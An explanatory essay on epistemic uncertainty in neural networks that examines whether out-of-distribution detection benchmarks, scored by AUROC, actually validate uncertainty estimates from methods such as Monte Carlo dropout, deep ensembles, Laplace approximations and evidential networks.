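# Do out-of-distribution detection benchmarks validate epistemic uncertainty estimates?

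## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how do neural networks estimate it?

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that suitable further data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain with any amount of data, given the inputs available. A neural network that classifies images gives a probability for each class, and these probabilities mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers have built many methods for estimating the epistemic part separately, so that a system can pass unfamiliar cases to a person or developers can choose which examples to label next. They often test these estimates on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. A typical test takes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and checks whether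 the estimate is higher on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Researchers disagree about how much a good result shows because they disagree about what the estimate should measure.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the standard illustration of two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. Even the best possible model of the coin gives only even odds, but a dictionary shows that *kichwa* means head. A single forecast can also carry both kinds of uncertainty. In an example the paper takes from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on so little data that the estimate itself is uncertain.

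Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the data include one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric with one feature and disappears with two, which is why the definition above includes "given the inputs available". They also distinguish two sources of epistemic uncertainty. There may be too little data to find the best model in the chosen family (approximation uncertainty), or the family may contain no good model (model uncertainty). Most of the methods below address only approximation uncertainty, because a spread over the weights of one network design doesn't show whether another design would be better.

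The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is older than deep learning. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to risk analysis and reliability engineering. Senge and colleagues brought it to machine learning in 2014, and Kendall and Gal applied it to neural networks for computer vision in 2017.

### From one network to a distribution over networks

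Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well but give different answers on other inputs, and a single network's probabilities do not show this disagreement. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class network that assigns probability 1 to one class at a point far from all its training data, because the fitted curve extrapolates that way.

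The Bayesian remedy is to keep all the settings and weight them. A *prior* $p(\theta)$ assigns a probability to every setting $\theta$ of the weights before any data arrive. The *posterior* is the distribution that results from updating the prior on the training data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{Z}$$

Here $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the weights $\theta$ give to the observed labels, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Averaging the predictions of all settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability, gives the *posterior predictive distribution* for the label $y$ of a new input $x$:

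$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

The plausible settings give the same answer where the data determine it. Elsewhere their answers can differ, and how much they differ depends on both the prior and the data.

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary training already uses these ingredients. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of $p(D \mid \theta)$, and weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Training therefore searches for a peak of the posterior and discards the rest of the distribution. Recovering the rest is hard because $Z$ is an integral over all the network's weights, possibly billions, and nobody can compute it exactly.

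### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

Suppose for the moment that someone has the posterior. A number for epistemic uncertainty then comes from entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2 it is $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, in bits: zero for a certain outcome, one for a fair coin. Write $p_\theta$ for the prediction of one setting of the weights and $\bar p$ for the posterior average. The entropy of $\bar p$ is the *predictive entropy*. Since $\bar p$ is an average of the $p_\theta$,

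$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[-\sum_y p_\theta(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)\Big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p_\theta(y)$ inside the sum splits this in two:

$$H[\bar p] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p_\theta]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_y p_\theta(y)\log_2\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)}\Big]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

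The expected entropy is the average spread within each model's prediction, and it is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The other term is the average divergence of each model's prediction from the consensus. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, is never negative, and is zero exactly when all the models agree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives the split for Bayesian neural networks and interprets the mutual information as the epistemic part. It also gives a parallel split of the variance. Both interpretations are now standard, though *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) disputes that the two terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

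Two models with equal weight are enough to see the arithmetic.

| Predictions of the two models | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so a user who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. In the top row, the models are fairly confident in opposite classes, so one label would favour one model over the other by a factor of nine. In the middle row, both models give each class a probability of 0.5, so a label would not help the user choose between them.

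The formula came from that link to learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the example whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Computing that reduction directly requires entropies over a huge parameter space. They showed that it equals a difference between two entropies over labels, which is far easier to compute, and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

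However, mutual information measures only disagreement between the models. In the bottom row of the table, it is zero whether the two models are both right or both make the same mistake. Smith and Gal (2018) note in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so the epistemic estimate must be low whenever the average prediction is confident, no matter how unusual the input is. They also describe a case that mutual information handles well. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high predictive entropy but low mutual information.

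### How the main methods produce a number

*Monte Carlo dropout* is the easiest method to add to an existing network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step to prevent overfitting. Users normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. For one image, the method makes $T$ passes through the network, each with a different random set of units switched off, producing $T$ lists of class probabilities. Their average approximates the posterior predictive distribution, and putting the $T$ lists into the formula above gives the mutual information. For regression, the uncertainty estimate is the variance across passes plus a constant for noise.

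Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places its prior directly on functions. In their test on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, an ordinary dropout network and Monte Carlo dropout both predicted absurd values far beyond the training data, but the ordinary network did so with full confidence, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a wide band of uncertainty. The Bayesian interpretation has weaknesses, however. Smith and Gal mapped the method's uncertainty over a space of handwritten digits and found gaps where it missed part of the full Bayesian uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell object that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, while developers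 often fix the dropout rate without using the data.

Their own proposal, the *deep ensemble*, is blunter. One trains several networks (they recommend five) on the whole training set, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order, and averages the probabilities. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, a classical way to make ensemble members differ, and performance got worse; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. To get an epistemic number from $M$ networks, researchers use the same difference as before, which the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives as

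$$\text{MI} \approx H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

It is less clear what this approximates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and no step of their method samples from a posterior. But mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, because it requires the weights to be random. The five networks estimate it only if we treat them as five draws from the posterior. Otherwise the number is still informative, but it measures how much the prediction depends on randomness in training.

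The *Laplace approximation* stays with the posterior and describes it around one peak. It has three steps. First, train the network as usual to get weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ (the letters stand for "maximum a posteriori", the most probable setting). Second, measure how sharply the loss $\mathcal{L}$ curves there, in the form of its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Since the slope is zero at the minimum,

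$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})^{\top} \nabla^2\mathcal{L}\, (\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

Third, the method treats the posterior as the Gaussian that this parabola implies, centred on $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ with the inverse Hessian as its covariance. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the weights can move without hurting the fit. Sampling weights from it gives a set of predictions for the entropy formula. The full Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, so practitioners simplify it or apply the method to the last layer alone. Daxberger and colleagues mention that the width of the prior needs tuning, and that some researchers tune it partly on OOD data. Estimates tuned this way have an advantage on OOD detection benchmarks because they were tuned on the same kind of task.

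All these methods need several passes, several networks or an extra computation on the weights. *Distance-aware networks* need only a single pass, and estimate uncertainty by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced one called DUQ. Its network turns an image into a list of features, and each class has a centroid, a running average of the features of its training examples. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centroid and reports the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty. This fails if the network gives strange images the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. To discourage it, DUQ is trained with a penalty that keeps the output's sensitivity to changes in the input near a target value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues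 describe their explanation of why the penalty works as speculative, but removing the penalty made the results on a toy problem much worse.

SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), has a firmer mathematical basis. It caps the size of the weight matrices in the hidden layers. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, a tight enough cap guarantees that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs. A Gaussian process then replaces the last layer, with a variance that grows as features move away from those of the training set. To reduce computation, Liu and colleagues approximate the Gaussian process by a linear model on random features $\Phi$, with a Laplace approximation for its weights. Each class then gets a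 mean score $\Phi^{\top}\beta$ and a variance $\Phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\Phi$. SNGP thus approximates a posterior over the last layer only, treating the earlier layers as fixed. For their OOD tests, Liu and colleagues scored images with a different formula, the Dempster–Shafer metric, because it performed better.

Distance is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and the two can differ. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a label that depends on only one feature, and an input with an ordinary value for that feature but an enormous value for a second, irrelevant one. If the second feature is a medical measurement, a doctor would want a warning, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data don't determine which response is right. The distance also doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity in the input. An ambiguous image can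 land between two neighbouring centroids and an unfamiliar one far from all of them, but van Amersfoort and colleagues have no formal way to tell these cases apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports the same limitation in SNGP.

*Evidential networks* are trained to output an uncertainty directly, without a posterior over weights. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) describes a network whose last layer produces a non-negative number $e_k$, the "evidence", for each of $K$ classes. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The uncertainty is $u = K/S$, where $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$. With ten classes and no evidence, $S = 10$ and $u = 1$. Forty units of evidence for one class raise $S$ to 50 and lower $u$ to 0.2. The training loss is lower when the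 average probabilities are close to the labels and the Dirichlet is narrow, and an extra penalty pushes misleading evidence towards zero.

Training sets $u$ to whatever value lowers the loss. It never counts relevant training examples, although the word "evidence" suggests a tally of them. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses proposed for such networks give no incentive to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Ordinary probabilities have proper scoring rules, which are losses that are lowest on average for the true probabilities. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) generalised the 2022 result, concluding that there seems to be no loss that does the same for epistemic uncertainty.

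### The missing ground truth

The difficulty arises because a dataset only pairs each input with an outcome, such as an image with the label "cat". Outcomes can check ordinary probabilities, at least in bulk. For example, we can count how many of the days with a 70% forecast of rain were wet. But the dataset doesn't record how unsure a learner with this training set should have been about a particular image. The right value also depends on the rest of the training set. If we added a thousand similar pictures, a sensible epistemic estimate should fall, even though the image and its label stay the same. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that ground truth for uncertainty is usually unavailable, and the problem remains.

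Paplhám and colleagues define the *regret* at an input as the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which uses the true label probabilities. For a Bayesian model scored by the logarithm of its probabilities, mutual information equals the expected regret under the posterior. The natural check is to compare mutual information with the actual regret. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6. If the picture is so blurred that 0.6 is the true probability, the regret is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the true probability is 1, the regret is $\log_2(1/0.6)$, about 0.74 bits. An ordinary dataset provides only the single label "cat", which is compatible with both cases, so the regret remains unknown.

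Researchers have found partial substitutes. With synthetic data, they choose the true probabilities themselves. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) does this with a mixture of Gaussians and finds that a centroid-based method gives high epistemic uncertainty in all the corners far from the class centres, although the model's actual error is not high in all of them. Paplhám and colleagues use image sets such as CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each picture, and treat the distribution of those labels as the true one. That works to the extent that human disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the picture. For text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a stronger model's next-word probabilities as the reference. The study leaves out the largest size in one family of models because the reference becomes less trustworthy as the models under test approach it.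 Many evaluations of language models only check whether high uncertainty goes with wrong answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of that practice, objects that correctness is only a proxy for how uncertain the model should have been.

Regret would be an imperfect label for ignorance even if we knew its value. A network with almost no relevant data can still give the right probabilities for one image by luck. Its regret on that image is zero, even though a high epistemic estimate would have been reasonable. We can therefore use regret to judge epistemic estimates only across many inputs, where luck averages out.

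Most evaluations use neither synthetic data nor repeated labels. According to *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library of uncertainty methods, OOD detection is most often used in this field as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The rationale is that a network is most clearly ignorant about inputs from a distribution absent from its training data, and that a benchmark can label the source of an image but not the network's ignorance about it.

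## How does an out-of-distribution benchmark work, and why is it used to test uncertainty?

An OOD benchmark needs two existing datasets, one that supplies the training images and one that is kept out of training. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) follows the usual steps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The network is trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then run on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and SVHN's 26,032. Each test image gets an uncertainty score, here mutual information, and the benchmark measures how well these 36,032 scores separate the two datasets. All the network's predictions on SVHN are wrong, because it can only output one of CIFAR-10's ten classes and none of them is a digit, but the test uses only the uncertainty scores.

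The result depends on the formula for the score as well as on the network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) tests dropout with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the training distribution and SVHN as the OOD set. It reports a separation of 0.969 when the score is mutual information and 0.580 when the score is an epistemic measure based on squared error, where 0.5 is chance.

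Some shortcuts make the task too easy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues apply the same normalisation to both datasets, and they keep the network's internal normalisation fixed at values from the training set. If the network instead normalised each test batch by its own statistics, a batch made up entirely of SVHN house numbers would be easy to detect, but a deployed system rarely receives unfamiliar images in batches. They also do not tune a method on the OOD dataset that will test it, because anyone with advance access to SVHN could train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart.

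### Measuring the separation

The standard measure is the AUROC. Write $u(x)$ for the uncertainty score of an image. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(u(x_{\text{out}}) > u(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(u(x_{\text{out}}) = u(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Computing AUROC means comparing every OOD image with every in-distribution image and counting the pairs in which the OOD image scores higher. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

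| | In-distribution 0.1 | In-distribution 0.2 | In-distribution 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OOD 0.4** | right | right | wrong |
| **OOD 0.7** | right | right | right |
| **OOD 0.9** | right | right | right |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN there are about 260 million pairs. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD images scoring above a threshold against the share of in-distribution images scoring above it, as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest. In the example, the area under the curve is also 8/9.

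Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.906 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for a single ordinary network, 0.933 for an ensemble of five and 0.927 for DUQ. A year later, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* used a larger network and reported 0.944 for the entropy of a single network's prediction and 0.972 for the mutual information of a five-network ensemble. The larger single network scored higher than the ensemble of smaller ones, so scores from different papers are weak evidence of which uncertainty method is better unless the networks match.

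A deployed detector needs a single threshold, but the AUROC averages over all thresholds. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) also reports the *false positive rate at 95% true positives*. This is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution images, which count as the positives. In the example above, accepting at least 95% of the three in-distribution images means accepting all three, so the threshold must be at least 0.6. The detector then also accepts the OOD image with a score of 0.4, so the false positive rate is 1/3.

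This second number can change how good a detector looks. For CIFAR-10 against crops from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Liang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.3% for a simple baseline, but at the 95% threshold the baseline accepted 34.7% of the OOD images. Their method, ODIN, reduced this to 4.3%. They had tuned ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, the kind of access van Amersfoort and colleagues rule out. However, Liang and colleagues found that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

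Neither metric tests the size of an uncertainty, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score $u$ by $g(u)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, leaves that order unchanged. If we divide the six scores in the example by a thousand, the largest uncertainty falls to 0.0009, but the AUROC is still 8/9. The false positive rate doesn't change either, because the threshold moves with the scores. An estimate that matches the expected regret therefore gets the same AUROC as one that is a thousand times too small.

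The AUROC also doesn't depend on the order of scores within each dataset. If the CIFAR-10 images at 0.1 and 0.6 swapped scores, the AUROC would still be 8/9, even though the estimate would now rate a different image as the least familiar.

Real networks can also detect out-of-distribution inputs almost perfectly while assigning them high probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They used the probability of the predicted class as the score and reached an AUROC of 99% on one kind of noise, although the average probability on that noise was 83%. Anyone who read that probability as a confidence would have concluded that the noise was probably a digit.

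The AUTC metric, which *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) credits to Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, measures how separable the scores are. There is still no correct uncertainty to compare those scores with.

### How a detection task became evidence about uncertainty

In early work on dropout, Gal and Ghahramani illustrated uncertainty in classification by rotating an image of the digit 1 step by step and passing each rotated image through a network 100 times. The network's prediction changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7 as the image turned, and for some rotations the scores of competing classes overlapped widely across the passes. This demonstration used one image rather than a second dataset, and it gave no overall score for comparing methods.

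Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced an out-of-distribution benchmark in October 2016. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposed existing datasets for it because earlier work often relied on low-quality or proprietary ones. They reported an AUROC of 95% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 85% for distinguishing MNIST digits from notMNIST, a set of printed letters. They wanted to flag errors and unfamiliar inputs, and did not claim to measure epistemic uncertainty. They warned that the softmax probability, the ordinary output of a classifier, has a "poor direct correspondence to confidence".

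Two months later, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a similar set-up to judge uncertainty estimates instead, by checking whether a network was more uncertain on a dataset unlike its training data. They trained on MNIST and tested on the letters in notMNIST, then trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. It is now common to train on CIFAR-10 and test on SVHN. They plotted histograms of predictive entropy instead of computing an AUROC. Monte Carlo dropout gave some letters an entropy near zero, while their ensemble's entropy on letters rose as they added networks.

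Other papers soon adopted the letters test. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) used it and specified that the network should ideally give all ten digits equal probability, since no letter belongs to a digit class. A network trained with only weight decay had a median entropy of almost zero on the letters. The plots in these early papers showed the size of the uncertainty, which AUROC does not measure. A network with almost no entropy on letters can still have an AUROC near 1 if its entropy on digits is even lower.

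Kendall and Gal explicitly connected the test to epistemic uncertainty in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They trained a network to label the parts of street scenes and then showed it indoor scenes. Its average epistemic variance rose from 1.36 to 11.8 (in thousandths). Their aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, although they concluded that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't increase on unfamiliar data. They also trained networks on a quarter of the street scenes and on half of them, and the epistemic variance on street scenes fell as the training set grew. This checks the estimate against the definition of epistemic uncertainty more directly than a benchmark with one trained network and two datasets, which doesn't test whether more data reduces the estimate.

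By 2021, OOD detection was standard evidence for the quality of uncertainty estimates. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential methods, found it in "almost all the surveyed works". Van Amersfoort and colleagues had used the separation of two test sets to "assess the quality of our uncertainty estimation". Recent papers still draw the same inference. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, describes strong OOD detection as "an indication of a good epistemic uncertainty representation". *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) says more cautiously that stronger detection "suggests that the estimated uncertainty is more informative".

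*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that a new training method raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) against SVHN from 0.633 to 0.882, and calls this "substantially improved epistemic uncertainty modeling". The detection score was one minus the probability of the top class, which rises for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. The higher AUROC is therefore evidence of a better detector, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty improved.

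### The premises of the inference

Four premises connect a high AUROC to a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

1. A good epistemic estimate is high on OOD inputs.
2. It is low on in-distribution inputs.
3. Little else would produce the separation.
4. The chosen datasets represent the shifts that matter.

Some researchers treat premise 1 almost as a definition. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* defines epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is "high for a previously unseen x" and falls once that input is added to the training set. But the CIFAR-10 test images are also new to the network, so the benchmark also needs premise 2, that training on similar images has already removed most of the uncertainty about them. Both premises are open to dispute. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), for example, argues that Bayesian uncertainty doesn't in general detect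 OOD inputs.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that a good estimate will separate the datasets. To conclude that an estimate is good because it separates them, we also need premise 3. One argument for premise 3, from *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, is that a measure that mixes in aleatoric uncertainty will flag ambiguous in-distribution images as OOD, so a purer epistemic measure should do better. This advantage is hard to see on CIFAR-10. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, an ensemble's predictive entropy, which mixes the two kinds, reached 0.977 against SVHN, slightly above the 0.972 for mutual information. The paper notes that the problem often doesn't show up on standard datasets because they contain little aleatoric noise. Paplhám and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the ideal OOD detector doesn't depend on the prediction task at all.

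Premise 4 is needed to apply the result outside the benchmark. Images of house numbers are easy to obtain, but a hospital might want to detect a scan that shows a new type of disease, and van Amersfoort and colleagues observe that no reasonable OOD dataset exists for such a case. Scores also depend on which of the available datasets is used. The ensemble with an AUROC of 0.972 against SVHN reached only 0.913 against CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training set.

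### The case for the benchmark

The benchmark is easy to run because it needs no new labels or retraining, and one trained network can be tested on many OOD datasets. A method also can't do well by giving every input the same high uncertainty, because a constant score gives an AUROC of 0.5. Some uses depend mainly on the ranking. If a system only has to pass its least familiar cases to a person, its developers can set a threshold on any scale, so it matters little that AUROC ignores the size of the scores.

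OOD benchmark results sometimes agree with theory that doesn't involve OOD data. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network, and evidential networks were among the worst. This fits the proofs by Bengs and colleagues that evidential losses don't reward faithful uncertainty estimates. The agreement is only modest support for the benchmark, because the evidential networks also did worse than a single network at deciding when to abstain on ordinary ImageNet images, so their uncertainty estimates may have been poor in general.

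The best argument for the benchmark is that a bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a correct estimate would be higher on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 images, then an estimate that is lower on house numbers is wrong, even without premise 3. Premise 4 also matters less, because this is a fault even if no user ever submits a house number.

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found this kind of failure in Bayesian neural networks of various sizes. It tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and networks trained on MNIST against FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Large networks with a lot of data detected the OOD images well. But large networks with little data, and small networks with a lot of data, had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to be less uncertain about the unfamiliar images than about the familiar ones. Accuracy on the original test set would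 not have exposed this. But the AUROC alone can't show whether the approximation to the posterior caused the failure or the exact posterior would behave the same way.

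## Should a Bayesian posterior be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs?

If a network is less uncertain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, its estimate is wrong only if the exact posterior would be more uncertain about the unfamiliar ones. Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayes' rule does not guarantee disagreement elsewhere between weight settings that agree on the training data. Many researchers expect this disagreement, and therefore expect the exact posterior to be more uncertain about unfamiliar images. Whether the disagreement appears depends on the *prior over functions*, the distribution over input-output functions produced by drawing a network's weights at random from their prior. This distribution depends on the network's design as well as the prior on the weights, because the same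 random weights produce different functions in different designs.

### One observation, two exact posteriors

Gaussian processes make the argument easy to check, because in regression a short formula gives their exact posterior. A Gaussian process has a *kernel* $k(x, x')$, which is the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one observation at $x = 1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the function's value at any input $x$ is

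$$k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,1)^2}{k(1,1) + \sigma^2}$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the observation reduces it. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, we compare two kernels that both have a prior variance of 1 at $x = 1$. The linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$ is a prior over straight lines through the origin. The squared exponential kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, with a length scale of 1, is a prior over smooth curves whose values at distant inputs are almost unrelated.

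At $x = -1$ the linear kernel has $k(-1,1) = -1$, so the variance falls to $1 - 1/1.01$, or about 0.0099. The squared exponential kernel has $k(-1,1) = e^{-2}$, about 0.135, so the variance is still about 0.98.

| Kernel | $x = 1$ (observed) | $x = 0$ | $x = -1$ | $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| Squared exponential | 0.0099 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Both rows show exact posteriors. With the linear kernel, one point determines the whole line up to noise, so the prediction at $-1$ is as certain as the prediction at $1$, and the prediction at $0$ is more certain than either. Suppose a benchmark treated inputs within 0.5 of $x = 1$ as in-distribution and those within 0.5 of $x = -1$ as OOD. The linear posterior would have an AUROC of 0.5 and the squared exponential posterior an AUROC of 1. Since inference is exact in both cases, the benchmark would be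 measuring the difference between the two priors.

The squared exponential kernel does well because, as D'Angelo and Henning explain, its prior variance is the same everywhere and each training point lowers the variance only nearby. The posterior variance at an input is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of the training data's density there. For a kernel without these two properties, the posterior variance has no such connection to the data density.

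A neural network with random weights converges to a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider, with a kernel that depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function applied at each unit. D'Angelo and Henning compared several such kernels on 20 two-dimensional training points in two clusters. The most common activation function, the ReLU, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Uncertainty didn't follow the clusters with ReLU units, but with cosine units, whose kernel resembles the squared exponential, it was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. Networks of ordinary width gave similar results. When the training points formed two concentric rings, ReLU networks had low uncertainty in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings.

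D'Angelo and Henning also trained Gaussian processes to tell two handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 images, with FashionMNIST clothing images as the OOD set. The AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.996 depending on the kernel. Inference was exact every time, so the differences came from the priors. The ReLU kernel reached 0.995, even though it had looked poor on two-dimensional inputs, while the squared exponential kernel reached between 0.893 and 0.990 depending on its length scale.

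The squared exponential kernel measures distance pixel by pixel, and some clothing images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, which no length scale can fix. In the one-observation example, a length scale of 10 lowers the variance to 0.05 at the distant input $-1$, while a length scale of 0.1 leaves a variance of 0.98 at $x = 1.2$, which is close to the observation. The ReLU kernel's high score does not prove that its uncertainty tracks the data either. When D'Angelo and Henning searched slices of image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, the images they found barely resembled digits.

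They conclude that OOD detection cannot be used to judge an approximate posterior unless we already know that the exact posterior does well on the same task. This weakens the argument that a bad benchmark result is easy to interpret, because an unsuitable prior can also push the AUROC below 0.5.

### Where unfamiliarity and ignorance come apart

An input can be unfamiliar even though its answer follows from a rule the model has already learned. D'Angelo and Henning imagine a learner with only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which give different predictions for every input. Enough data from a limited range of inputs rule out $h$. The learner then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even far outside that range. In arithmetic, for example, a learner that has established that the rule is addition can add two numbers larger than any in its examples.

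Epistemic uncertainty can also be high for a familiar kind of input, if there are too few data to settle its answer. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients carry a certain gene variant. Its training set of 100 patients includes two carriers, one who responded to a drug and one who didn't. The next carrier comes from the same distribution as the training set, so a benchmark would count this patient as in-distribution. But if the other 98 patients tell us nothing about carriers, and we start with a flat prior on the chance of a response, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 9% to 91%. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high here, but the AUROC would penalise it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) objects that uncertainty-based detectors in general conflate high uncertainty with being OOD, and argues that representing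 epistemic uncertainty doesn't fix this.

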